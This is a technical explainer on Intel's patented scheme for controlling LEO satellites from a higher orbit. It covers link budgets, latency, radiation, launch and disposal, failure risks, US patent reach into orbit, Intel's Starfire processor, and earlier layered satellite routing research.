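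A larger telescope on the control satellite can make up the loss. Its diameter has to grow in proportion to the distance, so if LEO satellites used 10 cm telescopes, the control satellite would need a 38 cm telescope in MEO or a 1.8 m one in GEO. The MEO version looks practical. SES (2026) plans to have 28 meoSphere satellites in service at 8,000 km by 2030. Their lasers would relay up to 100 gigabits per second for customers including LEO constellations, and their computers would process data on board.

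Linking to many satellites is a harder problem than covering the distance. A laser beam that spreads by 15 microradians (millionths of a radian), a plausible figure, is only about 110 m wide after 7,510 km, so it can serve only one satellite at a time. In *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026), Naser, Tariq and colleagues note that aiming errors of a microradian can make a beam miss entirely. Mirrors must correct the laser's aim thousands of times a second, and finding a lost satellite again still causes outages.

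No control satellite could carry 3,500 such lasers. One laser that spent ten seconds on each satellite, including aiming, would need almost ten hours to reach them all. Reaching them all in five minutes, to keep up with a schedule like Starlink's, would take 117 lasers.

The upper tier could instead send its commands to a few LEO satellites, which would pass them on. *Lightspeed Data Compute for the Space Era* (2026) describes the typical LEO satellite as having four lasers, and each relay satellite would have to point one of them upward. The LEO network could stay connected without the links those lasers had provided, since *On-Demand Routing in LEO Mega-Constellations with Dynamic Laser Inter-Satellite Links* (2024) describes grids that switch some links off to save energy and still connect every satellite.

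With ten relays spread across a MEO satellite's view, no LEO satellite would be more than about 3,200 km from one, which adds 10 to 15 ms. Relays would also drift out of view, so the control satellite would have to switch to a new one every six or seven minutes, even with well-aligned orbits. The larger drawback is that orders would depend on the LEO laser network, as they do when they come from the ground, so a satellite whose lasers had failed would be unreachable.

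A wide radio beam could reach every satellite in view directly, but it could send each one only a little data. Suppose the control satellite transmits 100 watts over the whole visible shell, each LEO satellite has an antenna 10 cm on a side and a typical noise temperature of 500 kelvin, and the energy per bit is ten times the noise density. The farthest satellites could receive about 80 kilobits per second. The result is similar for MEO and GEO because the shell looks smaller from GEO, so the beam can be narrower, which offsets the greater distance.

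Shared among thousands of satellites, that rate gives each one about 20 bits per second, or 300 bits per 15-second slot. Identifying one satellite out of 11,000 takes 14 bits, so 300 bits could specify where a satellite should point five lasers but would leave little room for routing tables. A meoSphere satellite will have 20 kilowatts of power, and using half of that for the beam would raise the rate a hundredfold. Using narrower beams in turn would also help. Either way, every LEO satellite would need an upward-facing antenna.

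### Which tasks can wait

Mobile network engineers sort control tasks by how quickly each needs an answer. *AI Lifecycle-Aware Feasibility Framework for Split-RIC Orchestration in NTN O-RAN* (Tarchi, 2026) applies this approach to satellites. A slow controller handles decisions that can take more than a second, and a faster one handles those that need an answer within 10 ms to 1 second. Decisions such as moving a beam or handing over a user often need an answer in less than 10 ms. The table combines these limits with the round trips in the example and Starlink's schedule.

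| Control task | Time available | Suitable places |
|---|---|---|
| Steering beams, choosing which dish transmits next | Often under 10 ms | The LEO satellite itself |
| Moving traffic off a failed link | 10 ms to 1 second | LEO, the ground or MEO; GEO is slow |
| Planning links and routes | Seconds to minutes | Any |
| Warning of possible collisions | Usually hours | Any |
| Updating software | Hours to days | Any |

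Even control from the ground is too slow for the fastest tasks. Tarchi puts the round trip between a LEO satellite and a ground station at 20 to 40 ms, including network overhead. Baena, Testolina and colleagues (2025), in *Space-O-RAN*, simulated 6,545 Starlink satellites and found that each consistently had neighbors it could reach within 10 ms. Clusters of LEO satellites could therefore work together to make some quick decisions that neither the ground nor the upper tier could make in time.

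The choice of orbit matters most when a link fails. A full 200-gigabit-per-second laser link would lose 10 gigabits of data during the 50 ms that a MEO satellite needs to respond, and 47 gigabits during the 235 ms that a GEO satellite needs. MEO would be a reasonable choice for satellites far from any ground station. But Starlink's dishes can already switch to a spare path on their own, which is faster than waiting for a MEO satellite to respond.

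Even GEO's delay is negligible for planning. A round trip of 294 ms is 2% of a 15-second slot, and in SpaceX's patent, the plan goes out minutes ahead. But much of the information used for planning and collision warnings comes from the ground and would first have to travel up to the control satellite.

So delay doesn't rule out Intel's idea for the work Intel mainly wants to move, but it isn't a reason to move that work either.

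### Radiation

The Earth's magnetic field traps fast particles in two rings called the Van Allen belts. The inner belt holds mostly protons and the outer one mostly electrons. Radiation in the belts wears out chips and solar cells over the years, and a single particle can flip bits in memory or destroy a circuit immediately. Engineers measure the accumulated dose in rads or krads (1,000 rads).

*On the viability of Transatlantic Quantum Entanglement Distribution* (2026) calculated the yearly radiation dose behind 4 mm of aluminum for circular orbits between 500 and 35,000 km, and found high doses from about 1,000 to 6,000 km. Intel's example height for MEO, about 6,000 km, is at the upper edge of this zone, while SES's satellites fly above it. A satellite in Intel's high elliptical orbit would cross the zone twice each time it circled the Earth.

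Other estimates show how much the dose depends on shielding as well as height. The figures for 600 km and GEO come from *Orbital Data Centers* (2026). *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) reports Google's estimate for a low sun-synchronous orbit. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) models an orbit at 1,600 km.

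| Orbit | Shielding | Dose over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun-synchronous (Google) | 10 mm of aluminum | 0.75 krad |
| 600 km, sun-synchronous | 3.5 mm of aluminum | About 5 krad |
| 1,600 km, sun-synchronous | About 20 mm of water and aluminum | About 5 krad |
| GEO | About 5 mm of aluminum | About 20 krad |

Shielding that thin would protect commercial AI chips poorly in GEO. Bargatin and colleagues cite a Google test in which an AI chip's memory began to show irregularities above 2 krad, although the chip ran full workloads without permanent failure up to 15 krad. At 4 krad a year, a chip in GEO would pass 2 krad in six months and 15 krad in less than four years. These times are only a rough guide, because Google tested with protons and most of the dose in GEO comes from electrons, which thicker metal stops more easily.

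One remedy is to cover the computer with metal, and 10 mm of aluminum around a half-meter cube weighs about 40 kg, which is acceptable for a few control satellites. Radiation-hardened chips are another option, but they are slow. In a comparison by Gardill and colleagues, a commercial Snapdragon chip was 59 times faster than the hardened RAD750 processor at one task and 140 times faster at another. The Snapdragon also ran on the International Space Station without radiation errors, but the station flies low and its hull provides shielding.

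Radiation makes the upper tier more expensive, since computers in a low orbit need less shielding and those on the ground need none. It does not rule the tier out. Satellites already survive for years in medium Earth orbit (MEO), which SES has used since 2014. Planning routes should need only a few chips, and an operator could afford to protect them.

### Launch, repair and disposal

Putting a kilogram into MEO at 8,060 km takes 44% more energy than putting it into orbit at 550 km, and GEO takes 71% more, ignoring air resistance and the Earth's rotation. The difference in propellant is larger, because a rocket has to lift the propellant it will burn later. If the tilt of the orbit stays the same, moving a satellite from 550 km to MEO requires a total speed change of 2.3 km/s, compared with 3.8 km/s for GEO. With a typical chemical engine (exhaust at 3.1 km/s), each kilogram delivered to MEO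 needs about 1.1 kg of propellant, and each kilogram delivered to GEO needs 2.4 kg.

The total would still be small next to the lower tier. If three control satellites weighed two tonnes each, they would weigh about 20 tonnes altogether in low orbit, including the fuel to reach GEO. One or two Falcon 9 launches could carry that, while SpaceX has needed hundreds for Starlink. As a rough guide to price, *SES orders 28 MEO satellites* (Forrester, 2026) reports that the part of each satellite built by the manufacturer K2 Space costs about $15 million, without the communications equipment that SES adds.

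Electric engines would use much less propellant, but their thrust is so low that the climb takes months, much of it inside the radiation belts. *The START mission* (2026), a plan for a small satellite that would study the asteroid Apophis in 2029, shows how much shielding a slow climb can require. The satellite's electronics can take 80 krad, and 2.2 mm of aluminum would not keep the dose below that, so the design uses at least 3 mm, with more around the computer and memory.

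The ground's clearest advantage is repair, since a technician can replace a failed server there within hours. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) calls servicing by other satellites "underdeveloped" and says operators may have to retire data centers in space more often than other satellites. Robots might eventually swap parts, but for now an operator would have to launch spares. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) points out that makers of commercial processors don't generally design them for robots to plug in and out repeatedly.

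One of Intel's arguments for higher orbits is that satellites there last longer. This argument is weaker if processors become outdated within a few years, as Bargatin and colleagues expect. A control satellite that worked for 15 years would spend most of that time with an outdated computer, though this matters less for planning routes than for selling AI computing.

Disposal is easy in a low orbit, where air drag eventually brings a dead satellite down. SpaceX's Michael Nicolls said that lowering satellites to 480 km would shorten this descent from four years to a few months, RCR Wireless reports. At 8,060 km or in GEO there is practically no drag, so a dead satellite stays up indefinitely. Bringing a satellite down from MEO takes a speed change of about 1.1 km/s, and the propellant for that would weigh more than 40% as much as the satellite. GEO operators usually move old satellites about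 300 km higher instead, which takes only 0.01 km/s but leaves them in space. Both methods work only if the satellite still responds to commands.

### If a control satellite fails

If a single MEO satellite controlled every LEO satellite it could see, its failure would leave about 3,500 of them without a controller. The failure of a GEO satellite would leave 4,700. Each loss does more damage when there are fewer control satellites, though SES argues that a few widely spaced satellites present a different kind of target from a dense constellation. An attacker who took over a control satellite could also send commands to thousands of others.

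Customers would notice first, because a plan like the one in SpaceX's patent runs out within ten minutes. LEO satellites could still avoid possible collisions on their own for a while, but their information about other satellites would become outdated and the collision risk would grow quickly.

Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, estimated how soon two objects would pass close enough to risk a collision if every satellite in LEO stopped maneuvering. They divided LEO into layers 1 km thick, counted the objects in each, and treated them like molecules in a gas. The expected wait was 164 days in January 2018, 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days in May 2026. The last figure implies a one-in-three chance of such an approach within 24 hours.

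This is a worst case for the failure of a control satellite, because Thiele and colleagues assume that satellites of all operators lose control at once, including control of their orientation, and count any approach within 10 m as a possible collision. With a limit of 4.8 m, the wait for such an approach in 2025 would have been 23 days. Operators can also choose safer orbits. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* describes how to arrange the orbits of two neighboring satellites so that they stay a minimum distance apart even after a total loss of control.

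The obvious remedy is to use more than one control satellite. If one of three in GEO failed, the other two would still cover about 92% of the shell. The gap would be directly below the failed satellite, and a LEO satellite would take at most 35 minutes to cross it. A ten-minute plan could expire during the crossing, so the satellites would need a longer plan or a relay through their neighbors. In Naser and colleagues' design, LEO satellites follow precomputed tables when they lose contact with the ground, and the same approach could work here.

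Spare satellites don't help if the same cause disables them all. A faulty software update could do that, as one did to Starlink's ground clusters in 2025. A solar storm could too, and it would threaten the control satellites just when LEO satellites most needed guidance. During the May 2024 storm, nearly half of all active LEO satellites maneuvered within three days because the upper atmosphere had swelled and increased their drag. Thiele and colleagues note that errors in predicted positions can reach several kilometers in such conditions. Intel's ground control center is a useful backup if it runs separately tested software.

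An operator could also spread the control software over a few dozen LEO satellites. Their commands could cross the shell faster than commands from GEO, they would receive less radiation, and losing one would matter little if the others had copies of the routes. They would need replacing every few years, but their computers would need replacing that often anyway. However, they would depend on the laser network they control. If a bad set of routes broke that network, a control satellite in the upper tier with its own radio link could still reach thousands of LEO satellites within a second, while a ground station would have to wait for each one to pass overhead.

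## What the filing secures for Intel and what Intel builds for space

An operator that spread its control software over a few dozen LEO satellites might still need Intel's permission. Claim 1, as first written, covers handing control to any center off the Earth, whatever its altitude. Whether Intel could demand a license depends on the wording the patent office finally allowed, and on where the operator keeps its computers and registers its satellites.

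### What each document allows

Intel's application, published in June 2023, put the idea on record, so patent offices can cite it against anyone who later tries to patent the same thing. Publication did not give Intel the power to stop others from using the idea. US law does let a patent owner collect a reasonable royalty for use between publication and grant, which for Intel runs from June 2023 to February 2026. But whoever used the invention must have known of the application, and the granted claim must be substantially the same as the published one. If the examiner made Intel narrow its claims, Intel has probably lost that royalty.

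The patent, granted in February 2026, allows Intel to sue anyone who makes, uses, sells or imports the claimed invention in the United States without permission. This right should last until the early 2040s if Intel pays the renewal fees, the first of which is due in August 2029. Other companies' patents still apply to Intel. For example, Intel might need a license from SpaceX if it planned links in the upper tier the way SpaceX's 2026 patent describes.

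Intel can't enforce the continuation published in August 2026 until the patent office grants it, and it would expire at about the same time as the first patent. It is valuable because Intel can write new claims after seeing what competitors build.

Claim 1 as published requires a command to the space center, so it might not cover a takeover that the space center starts on its own after the ground center fails. The description allows for such a takeover, so Intel could try to claim it in the continuation.

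None of these documents shows that Intel will build the network. US law requires a patent application to include a description that a skilled engineer could follow, but it doesn't require a prototype. An owner can also keep a patent for its full term without ever using the invention. Companies also file patents to earn license fees or to have something to bargain with if a competitor sues. Patent lawyers at Sterne Kessler encourage companies to file early, warning that those that wait for the engineering of orbital data centers to mature will find the best ideas already claimed. They also advise tying claims to specific, tested solutions. Intel's filing doesn't do this, since it gives few numbers and lists three possible orbits.

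An FCC license application is better evidence of a plan to build, because an operator needs permission to use radio frequencies. SpaceX and Starcloud have both filed applications for their orbital data centers.

### How US patents reach into orbit

A patent normally applies only inside the country that granted it, and no country owns outer space. A LEO satellite also passes over many countries each day, so the country below it would be a poor basis for deciding which law applies. Congress addressed this in 1990 by adding section 105 to Title 35 of the U.S. Code, which covers patents. Section 105 treats making, using or selling an invention on a space object under US jurisdiction or control as happening in the United States.

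Section 105 has two exceptions. The first is for objects that an international agreement handles differently. For example, the International Space Station partners agreed to treat activity in each module as taking place in the country that registered it. The second is for objects on another country's registry, which US patents reach only if that country has agreed.

The country of registry therefore matters more than who owns or controls the satellite. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, the "launching state" registers a space object. According to the patent lawyers Stevens and Hopfinger, that can be the country that launches the object, the one that pays for the launch, or the one whose territory or launch site the rocket uses. If a Luxembourg company launches a satellite from Florida, Luxembourg and the United States can both be launching states, and they then have to agree on which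 of them registers it. An operator that wanted to avoid US patents would have a reason to prefer the foreign registry.

Stevens and Hopfinger write that section 105 made the United States the only country that generally applies its patent law to its own space objects. Foley & Lardner's *Private Space Activity and the Advantages of U.S. Patents* (2023) calls the law "unique and advantageous" for patent owners. The law helps them most against American operators. If the Chinese constellation Qianfan copied Intel's design exactly, using Chinese satellites and control centers in China, Intel's US patent would not apply.

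### When the parts lie in different countries

The law firm Knobbe Martens recommends writing patent claims around work done on Earth. Its advice concerns repair and assembly in orbit, but one suggestion, to claim a processor on Earth that sends instructions to space, closely matches Intel's claims 1 and 2. If the computer that sends the handover instruction is in Virginia, the invention is in the United States even if every satellite is registered abroad.

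The table applies the law to claim 1 as published. The granted version may be narrower.

| Where the computer ordering the handover is | Does the US patent reach it? |
|---|---|
| On the ground in the United States | Probably, whatever the satellites' registry |
| On the ground in another country | Uncertain, and unlikely if the operator is also abroad |
| On a satellite on the US registry | Probably, through section 105 |
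| On a satellite on a foreign registry | No, unless that country has agreed to it |

The second row is uncertain because of a 2005 case about BlackBerry, whose maker ran a key email relay in Canada. A US appeals court held that customers could still infringe a claim on the whole system, since they controlled it and benefited from it in the United States. It also held that nobody had infringed the method claims in the United States, because one step took place in Canada. An American operator that remotely ran a handover computer in Canada could expect a similar argument. Having customers in the United States would probably not be enough for infringement, because Intel's claim 1 covers the computer and not the dishes.

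Intel could close part of this gap by using the continuation to claim the orbital data center itself. A manufacturer that built one in California would be making the invention in the United States, even if the satellite were later registered in another country. Protection in other countries would require patents there. Intel would have needed to apply for those before the first publication in June 2023, or very soon after it in the few countries with a grace period, because most countries refuse patents on ideas already public.

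When the US government or its contractors use a patented invention for the government, as in a military constellation, the patent owner can seek compensation but cannot block the use. This weakens Intel's position with the kind of customer that has the best reason to want a backup in orbit.

Intel would also have to prove that an operator used the invention. Outside measurements of Starlink could not show where its scheduler runs, and customers might not be able to see a handover between two control centers. Unless the operator described its system publicly, Intel would have little evidence before a court ordered the operator to disclose its records.

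### Starfire, a processor for single satellites

Intel's current product for space is much smaller than the proposed network. In July 2026, Intel presented Starfire, a spacecraft processor that combines eight general-purpose cores with a graphics unit and a neural processing unit, a circuit specialized for running AI models. Intel designed it for the US government as a version of its Panther Lake laptop chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's new space-grade Starfire chip is a Panther Lake SoC*. Intel also worked with the government on space processors in 1998, when it gave the Department of Energy a free license to develop space and defense chips from its Pentium design, according to JPL's *NASA to Have Access to Radiation-Hardened Pentium Chip* (1998).

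Starfire comes in two versions:

- The low-power version draws 10 watts and performs up to 45 trillion operations per second.
- The performance version draws 35 watts and performs up to 75 trillion.

The smaller version therefore does about twice as much work per watt, which matters on a satellite with limited power. Both versions run Ubuntu Linux and use the same instruction set as most PCs and servers, so developers can reuse much of the software they wrote for computers on the ground.

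Intel rates the chip for temperatures from −55 to 125 °C and for more than ten years of service, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Intel Readies Starfire Space Processor for Onboard Satellite AI*. Its resistance to radiation was still unknown when Intel launched the chip. Sean O'Neill, deputy director of product development at Intel Government Technologies, expected radiation tests to finish and samples to be available by the end of September 2026, and said customers should get the chip by the end of the year.

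Sources disagree about whether Starfire's first flight has been scheduled. ExecutiveBiz reported that federal agencies had discussed putting it on an experimental mission but had not scheduled one. A few weeks later, the analyst Cavalier (2026) wrote in *Intel's New Space-Grade SoC for Space Computing and AI* that a mission was scheduled for later in 2026. The plan may have advanced in between, but he doesn't name the mission.

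### Where Starfire would fit in the two-tier design

Intel intends Starfire for routine jobs on a spacecraft, such as handling telemetry and commands, and for AI tasks such as finding objects in images. An imaging satellite could use it to pick out interesting pictures before sending them down, an approach Denby and Lucia proposed. Cavalier notes that Intel does not market the chip for orbital data centers, whose AI systems need kilowatts or megawatts.

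The lower-tier satellites in Intel's patent filing could use the 10-watt version, but they are so simple that they would hardly need it. An operator that bought one for every satellite would have less reason to pay for an upper tier, at least for processing images.

Starfire's usefulness in the upper tier depends on the job. Matching the peak AI speed of one Nvidia H100, which draws up to 700 watts, would take about 26 of the 35-watt chips, drawing around 900 watts in total. That makes Starfire a poor choice for the computing service for LEO satellites described in Intel's filing. Planning routes relies more on ordinary processor cores, so a control satellite might need only a few Starfire chips. The ten-year service life would also suit a satellite in a high orbit better than a LEO satellite that its operator replaces after about five years.

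Radiation could still rule out the chip. Based on the yearly dose in the previous section, a chip in GEO behind 5 mm of aluminum would absorb about 40 krad in ten years. Intel is testing the chip for both accumulated dose and hits by single particles.

Starfire is best suited to a satellite that collects a lot of data and has to sort it on board. It doesn't fit either tier especially well.

### Space-BACN and lasers that work with any constellation

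Intel has also worked on the links between satellites. In October 2022 it announced that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had chosen it for the first phase of the Space-Based Adaptive Communications Node program, or Space-BACN. Satellite operators use different laser signals, so satellites from different constellations often can't communicate with each other. DARPA wanted a cheap terminal that could switch between these signals and translate between them.

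Intel said at the time that DARPA had divided the work into three parts. CACI, Mbryonics and Mynaric would design the optical head, which aims the laser. Intel, II-VI Aerospace and Defense, and Arizona State University would each work on the modem, which turns data into light signals and back. SpaceX, Telesat, SpaceLink, Viasat and an Amazon subsidiary would work out the commands needed to link two operators' satellites.

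Intel based its modem on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, so the modem could support a new signal format. Intel planned to add three small chips in the same package: one to process the signal and correct errors, one to convert between analog and digital signals, and one to handle the light.

The first phase was to last 14 months and end with a review of the preliminary design. DARPA would then choose some of the teams for an 18-month second phase to build engineering units. On that schedule, the first phase would have ended around the end of 2023 and the second in mid-2025. Intel's selection in 2022 therefore covered a design, and Intel would have needed a place in the second phase to build a working modem. In September 2025, Intel gave up control of Altera, the business behind the FPGA, by selling 51% of it to the investment firm Silver Lake.

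This kind of modem would be useful in an upper tier that served several operators, because one control satellite could link to constellations with different lasers. The modem connects to the optical head by fiber, so an operator could in principle pair it with the larger telescope needed for a link to MEO. But DARPA was planning for links between LEO constellations, and a modem for a 7,500 km link would have to work with a much weaker signal.

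### Intel's other satellite patents

Palermo and colleagues filed *Edge Computing in Satellite Connectivity Environments* as an international application in December 2020. This kept open the option of seeking patents in many countries, which matters for a system whose ground stations may be anywhere. The application reached the US patent office in October 2022, and the office published it as US 2023/0156826 in May 2023.

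Intel's patent on fast links between satellites, US 12,278,690, is closer to the two-tier design. Palermo, Parker and colleagues describe finding a path through a satellite network and reserving it for urgent traffic. In *Multi-Orbit Satellite Data Center*, the satellite that Intel calls the "brain" would set up ultra-low-latency paths. An operator that adopted the whole design might therefore need to license more than one Intel patent.

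### Building or licensing the network

Intel has filed for a patent on the two-tier network but has not announced it as a product. Tom's Hardware credits Patentlyze with spotting the August application. Intel was promoting its Starfire chip at about the same time, but neither ExecutiveBiz's report on it nor Cavalier's analysis mentions the two-tier design.

Intel would need satellites, launches, radio licenses and a willing LEO operator to build the network itself. Licensing the patents or selling chips to an operator would be a much smaller step. SpaceX is the obvious candidate because it has the largest constellation and already does business with Intel. TechInsights' *SpaceX's Quiet AI Empire Revealed in Galactic S-1* (2026) lists a $55 billion chip factory with Intel among SpaceX's projects. A project that large would give Intel a strong reason to settle any patent dispute with SpaceX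 privately.

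## Networks designed with two or more layers of satellites

Researchers began designing networks that would run LEO satellites from higher orbits almost twenty years before Intel first filed its application. They worked out in detail how satellites in MEO and GEO could plan routes for the satellites below them, and tested some of these schemes in simulations.

### Routing through three layers

One of the earliest designs appears in *MLSR* (multilayered satellite routing), by Akyildiz, Ekici and Bender (2002). The network has satellites in LEO, MEO and GEO. Each MEO satellite manages the group of LEO satellites below it, and each GEO satellite manages a group of MEO satellites.

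LEO satellites measure the delay on each of their links and report it to the layer above. Planning routes for every LEO satellite separately would be too much calculation for a GEO satellite, so the MEO satellites reduce each LEO group to a single point on the network map. The GEO satellites plan routes between these points, and the MEO satellites then work out the detailed routes for individual LEO satellites. If a satellite that manages others fails, the satellites below it broadcast a request to the layer above and join the first satellite that answers, without help from the ground.

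Akyildiz and colleagues simulated LEO satellites at 1,375 km, MEO satellites at 12,000 km and three GEO satellites. They filled the LEO links with background traffic and sent packets between two distant points. With only LEO satellites, the delay rose to 2,100 ms and the network lost up to 34% of the packets. With all three layers, the delay settled at about 350 ms and the loss always stayed below 6%.

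This difference arose because packets in MLSR could bypass the congestion through the higher satellites, which carry customers' data as well as planning routes. The LEO-only network had fewer links, but it also used the shortest routes available, so the location of the route planning does not explain the difference.

In the simulation, traffic also switched back and forth between LEO and MEO when the LEO links were almost full. The next set of routes, up to 100 seconds later, moved the traffic to MEO. That emptied the LEO links, so the following set moved it back. This happened over only a small range of loads, but any planner that works from old measurements could cause the same problem.

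### How LEO satellites get their routes from MEO

Three years later, Chen and Ekici (2005) proposed the Satellite Grouping and Routing Protocol (SGRP) in *A Routing Protocol for Hierarchical LEO/MEO Satellite IP Networks*. SGRP drops the GEO layer and uses the MEO satellites only for planning, while customers' data stays in LEO. Reports and routes travel to and from MEO over separate links, so congestion in LEO doesn't delay them.

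The reasons for planning in MEO resemble Intel's. LEO satellites have little processing power, and a gateway outside the polar regions usually has fewer than five of them in view. Reports from the others would have to pass through several satellites to reach the gateway, which adds traffic to the network.

Their example has 288 LEO satellites at 700 km and ten MEO satellites at 10,390 km. They based the two layers on Teledesic and ICO, two networks that companies planned in the 1990s and never completed. SGRP works as follows:

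1. **Grouping.** A LEO satellite can use any MEO satellite at least 10 degrees above its horizon. By Chen and Ekici's formula, each MEO satellite covers about 22% of the LEO layer, so a LEO satellite has about two to choose from on average. Its main manager is the one that will stay in view longest. A manager is responsible for 29 LEO satellites on average.
2. **Reporting.** Every four minutes, each LEO satellite measures the delay on the links to its neighbors, including the time that packets wait in line, and sends the results to its manager.
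3. **Sharing.** The MEO satellites pass these reports around their own orbit and across to the other one, until all ten have the same map of the LEO network.
4. **Calculating.** Each manager finds the fastest path from each of its own LEO satellites to every other LEO satellite. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths.
5. **Sending the routes.** The manager keeps the full paths and sends each LEO satellite a shorter table, which lists only the next satellite on the way to each destination. If the paths to every satellite in a distant group start with the same neighbor, a single entry covers the whole group.

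The groups have to change as the satellites move. Because orbits are predictable, an operator can work out a timetable of the changes in advance and load it onto every satellite. The groups stay fixed until a LEO satellite is about to lose sight of its manager. Every LEO satellite then switches to the manager that will stay in view longest. In the example, this happens 93 times a day, or every 15.5 minutes on average, and the timetable repeats daily.

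A group consists of positions in a grid rather than particular satellites. When a LEO satellite moves out of its position, its replacement takes over its routing information, so the managers can plan for a fixed grid even though the satellites in it keep changing.

If too many packets are waiting for one of its links, or if a neighboring satellite fails, a satellite reports the problem immediately instead of waiting for the next four-minute report. The managers then treat the affected links as infinitely slow and recalculate only the paths that used them. If the problem is congestion, they also keep long-distance traffic away from the surrounding links. Until the new tables arrive, the neighbors of a failed satellite send packets around it sideways.

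### What the simulations found

Chen and Ekici compared SGRP with an older scheme in which LEO satellites send data along the shortest path by distance, regardless of how busy it is. They also compared it with an ideal network in which every satellite always has up-to-date information on every delay.

When the links carried less than 3% of their capacity on average, all three performed about equally well. Above 8%, delays in the older scheme rose steeply on routes through busy regions. These averages are low because traffic was so uneven that some links were already full. SGRP stayed closer to the ideal, particularly when the satellites reported every two minutes rather than every eight.

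The next test shut down one satellite for 20 minutes on a route from Asia to North America. Delays were about 55% higher with the older scheme than with SGRP. When a single link was congested instead, they were about 13% higher. SGRP's delays in that test were within about half a millisecond of the ideal on average.

These results show the value of planning with a view of the whole network, but not that the planner should be in MEO, because Chen and Ekici did not simulate customers' delays with routes planned on the ground. They also recorded delays only once a minute, too coarse an interval to show the fraction of a second that a command takes to arrive.

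They compared MEO with the ground on only one measure, the amount of control traffic. For networks of up to about 600 LEO satellites, SGRP needed less than a system in which one gateway planned everything. An operator with dozens of gateways would need less control traffic than that single-gateway system, since most reports would cross fewer satellites before reaching a gateway.

SGRP would also be hard to scale. If ten managers shared Starlink's 11,000 satellites, each would need direct links to 1,100 of them, which would require far more lasers than a satellite could carry. The groups would probably change much more often, since the whole network regroups whenever a single satellite is about to lose its manager.

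SGRP already does most of what Intel describes for routing. Lower satellites send reports to a higher satellite, which plans the routes and sends back instructions. Intel adds the scheduling of antennas and frequencies, computing jobs for the LEO satellites, and a ground control center that can exchange roles with the one in space. Chen and Ekici published their scheme about 16 years before Intel's first filing. Because a patent has to cover something new, that may be why Intel's first claim is about handing over control. The earlier publication would also make it hard for Intel to use its continuation to claim route planning from a higher orbit in general.

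### Network controllers in GEO

In the 2010s, researchers returned to the idea using software-defined networking (SDN), a method from networks on the ground. In SDN, the equipment that forwards data follows simple rules written by a separate program called a controller. The controller needs a view of the whole network, so GEO is an obvious place to put it.

OpenSAN (2014) put the controllers on GEO satellites. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2014) proposed a similar design that uses broadcasts from GEO to set up the network quickly.

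In *Dynamic SDN Controller Placement in a LEO Constellation Satellite Network* (2018), Papa, de Cola and colleagues simulated a day of traffic on Iridium's 66 satellites, with seven gateways on the ground, and measured how long the first packet of a new data stream took to reach its destination. When that packet reaches a satellite that has no rule for it, the satellite sends a request to its controller and waits for the answer. If the path continues into an area run by another controller, a satellite there has to send a second request.

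With controllers in GEO, this took 320 to 335 ms, more than twice as long as with controllers on the LEO satellites themselves. Controllers at the gateways were faster than controllers in LEO when there were six or fewer. With seven or more, LEO was faster, because the gateways were so close together that additional controllers on the ground brought almost no benefit. Even with ten controllers, the typical delay in LEO was only 5% shorter than on the ground.

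Papa and colleagues also moved the LEO controllers to different satellites every hour to follow demand, which made the network about 20% faster on average than leaving them in place. They did not count the time the moves take. *Joint Optimization of Controller Placement and Switch Assignment* (Jiang, Li and Yang, 2025) includes it and gives an example in which the fastest arrangement, with a delay of 12 ms, is the wrong choice because switching to it takes 59 ms. Another arrangement has a delay of 14 ms but takes only 45 ms to switch to.

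Jiang and colleagues explain that researchers increasingly put controllers in LEO because satellites have to keep switching between controllers on the ground, and GEO is too far away. In *LEO Software Defined Networking Based on Onboard Controller*, Hu, Zhang and Tang place one controller in each LEO orbit, where each satellite has permanent links to the ones ahead and behind.

This research therefore moved away from the kind of design that Intel later filed. But the delay that Papa and colleagues found in GEO matters less for Intel, because it comes from asking the controller about each new stream of data. If a network sends out its routes in advance, as SpaceX's patent describes, customers' packets don't have to wait for an answer. Papa and colleagues also did not test controllers in MEO, where a request and its answer would take less than half as long as in GEO.

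The number of links, discussed in the previous section, is a more serious problem for Intel. Dong, Yin and colleagues (2021) write in *Switching-Aware Dynamic Control Path Planning for Software Defined Large-Scale LEO Satellite Networks* that earlier work assumed every LEO satellite could connect directly to a GEO controller, which they call unreasonable for a large constellation.

*Location Management in IP-based Future LEO Satellite Networks* (2021) describes a design that uses a few LEO satellites as relays. In each group, the LEO satellite nearest the equator collects its neighbors' reports and sends them to the GEO satellites. The top-level controller, a "super controller" on the ground, receives information about the whole network through the GEO satellites and is easy to repair and upgrade.

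Intel's filing describes no such relays. In the three-level design, the ground center is always at the top, while Intel's ground and space centers take turns in that role. Intel's version could keep working through a long failure on the ground, but it would need a more complicated handover.

None of this work led to a large layered network. *LEO Satellite Networking Relaunched* (2023) observed that research on multi-layer routing seemed to have slowed, and that LEO constellations operated without links to MEO or GEO satellites.

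### A data center at every height

Current interest in orbital data centers has revived the idea. In March 2026, Naser and colleagues proposed a network with computers in all three layers. The network would mainly connect ordinary phones directly to LEO satellites, and its data centers would serve both the satellites and users on Earth. Naser and colleagues argue that satellites that only relay data can't manage so many phones, which constantly move from one satellite's coverage to another's and interfere with each other.

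| Layer | Delay to the ground | Work |
|---|---|---|
| LEO | A few milliseconds | Connects phones, limits interference, runs AI models that have to respond quickly |
| MEO | Tens to low hundreds of milliseconds | Combines results from several LEO satellites, balances traffic and plans routes for a region |
| GEO | About 250 milliseconds | Keeps an overview of the network, sets policies, stores data, trains large AI models |

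Intel's proposal continues the work on layered routing. Naser and colleagues cite MLSR and SGRP as examples of schemes that choose paths by link condition alone. That is enough if satellites only relay data, but if they also process it, the fastest path could lead through a satellite with an empty battery, where the job would get stuck.

Their routes would therefore also depend on each satellite's power, temperature and spare computing capacity. A satellite with enough sunlight and a well-charged battery is in the green zone and can take any job. As it approaches the Earth's shadow it enters the yellow zone, where it accepts only light jobs that it can interrupt. In the red zone, it runs only essential systems and passes waiting jobs to other satellites or keeps them until it is back in sunlight.

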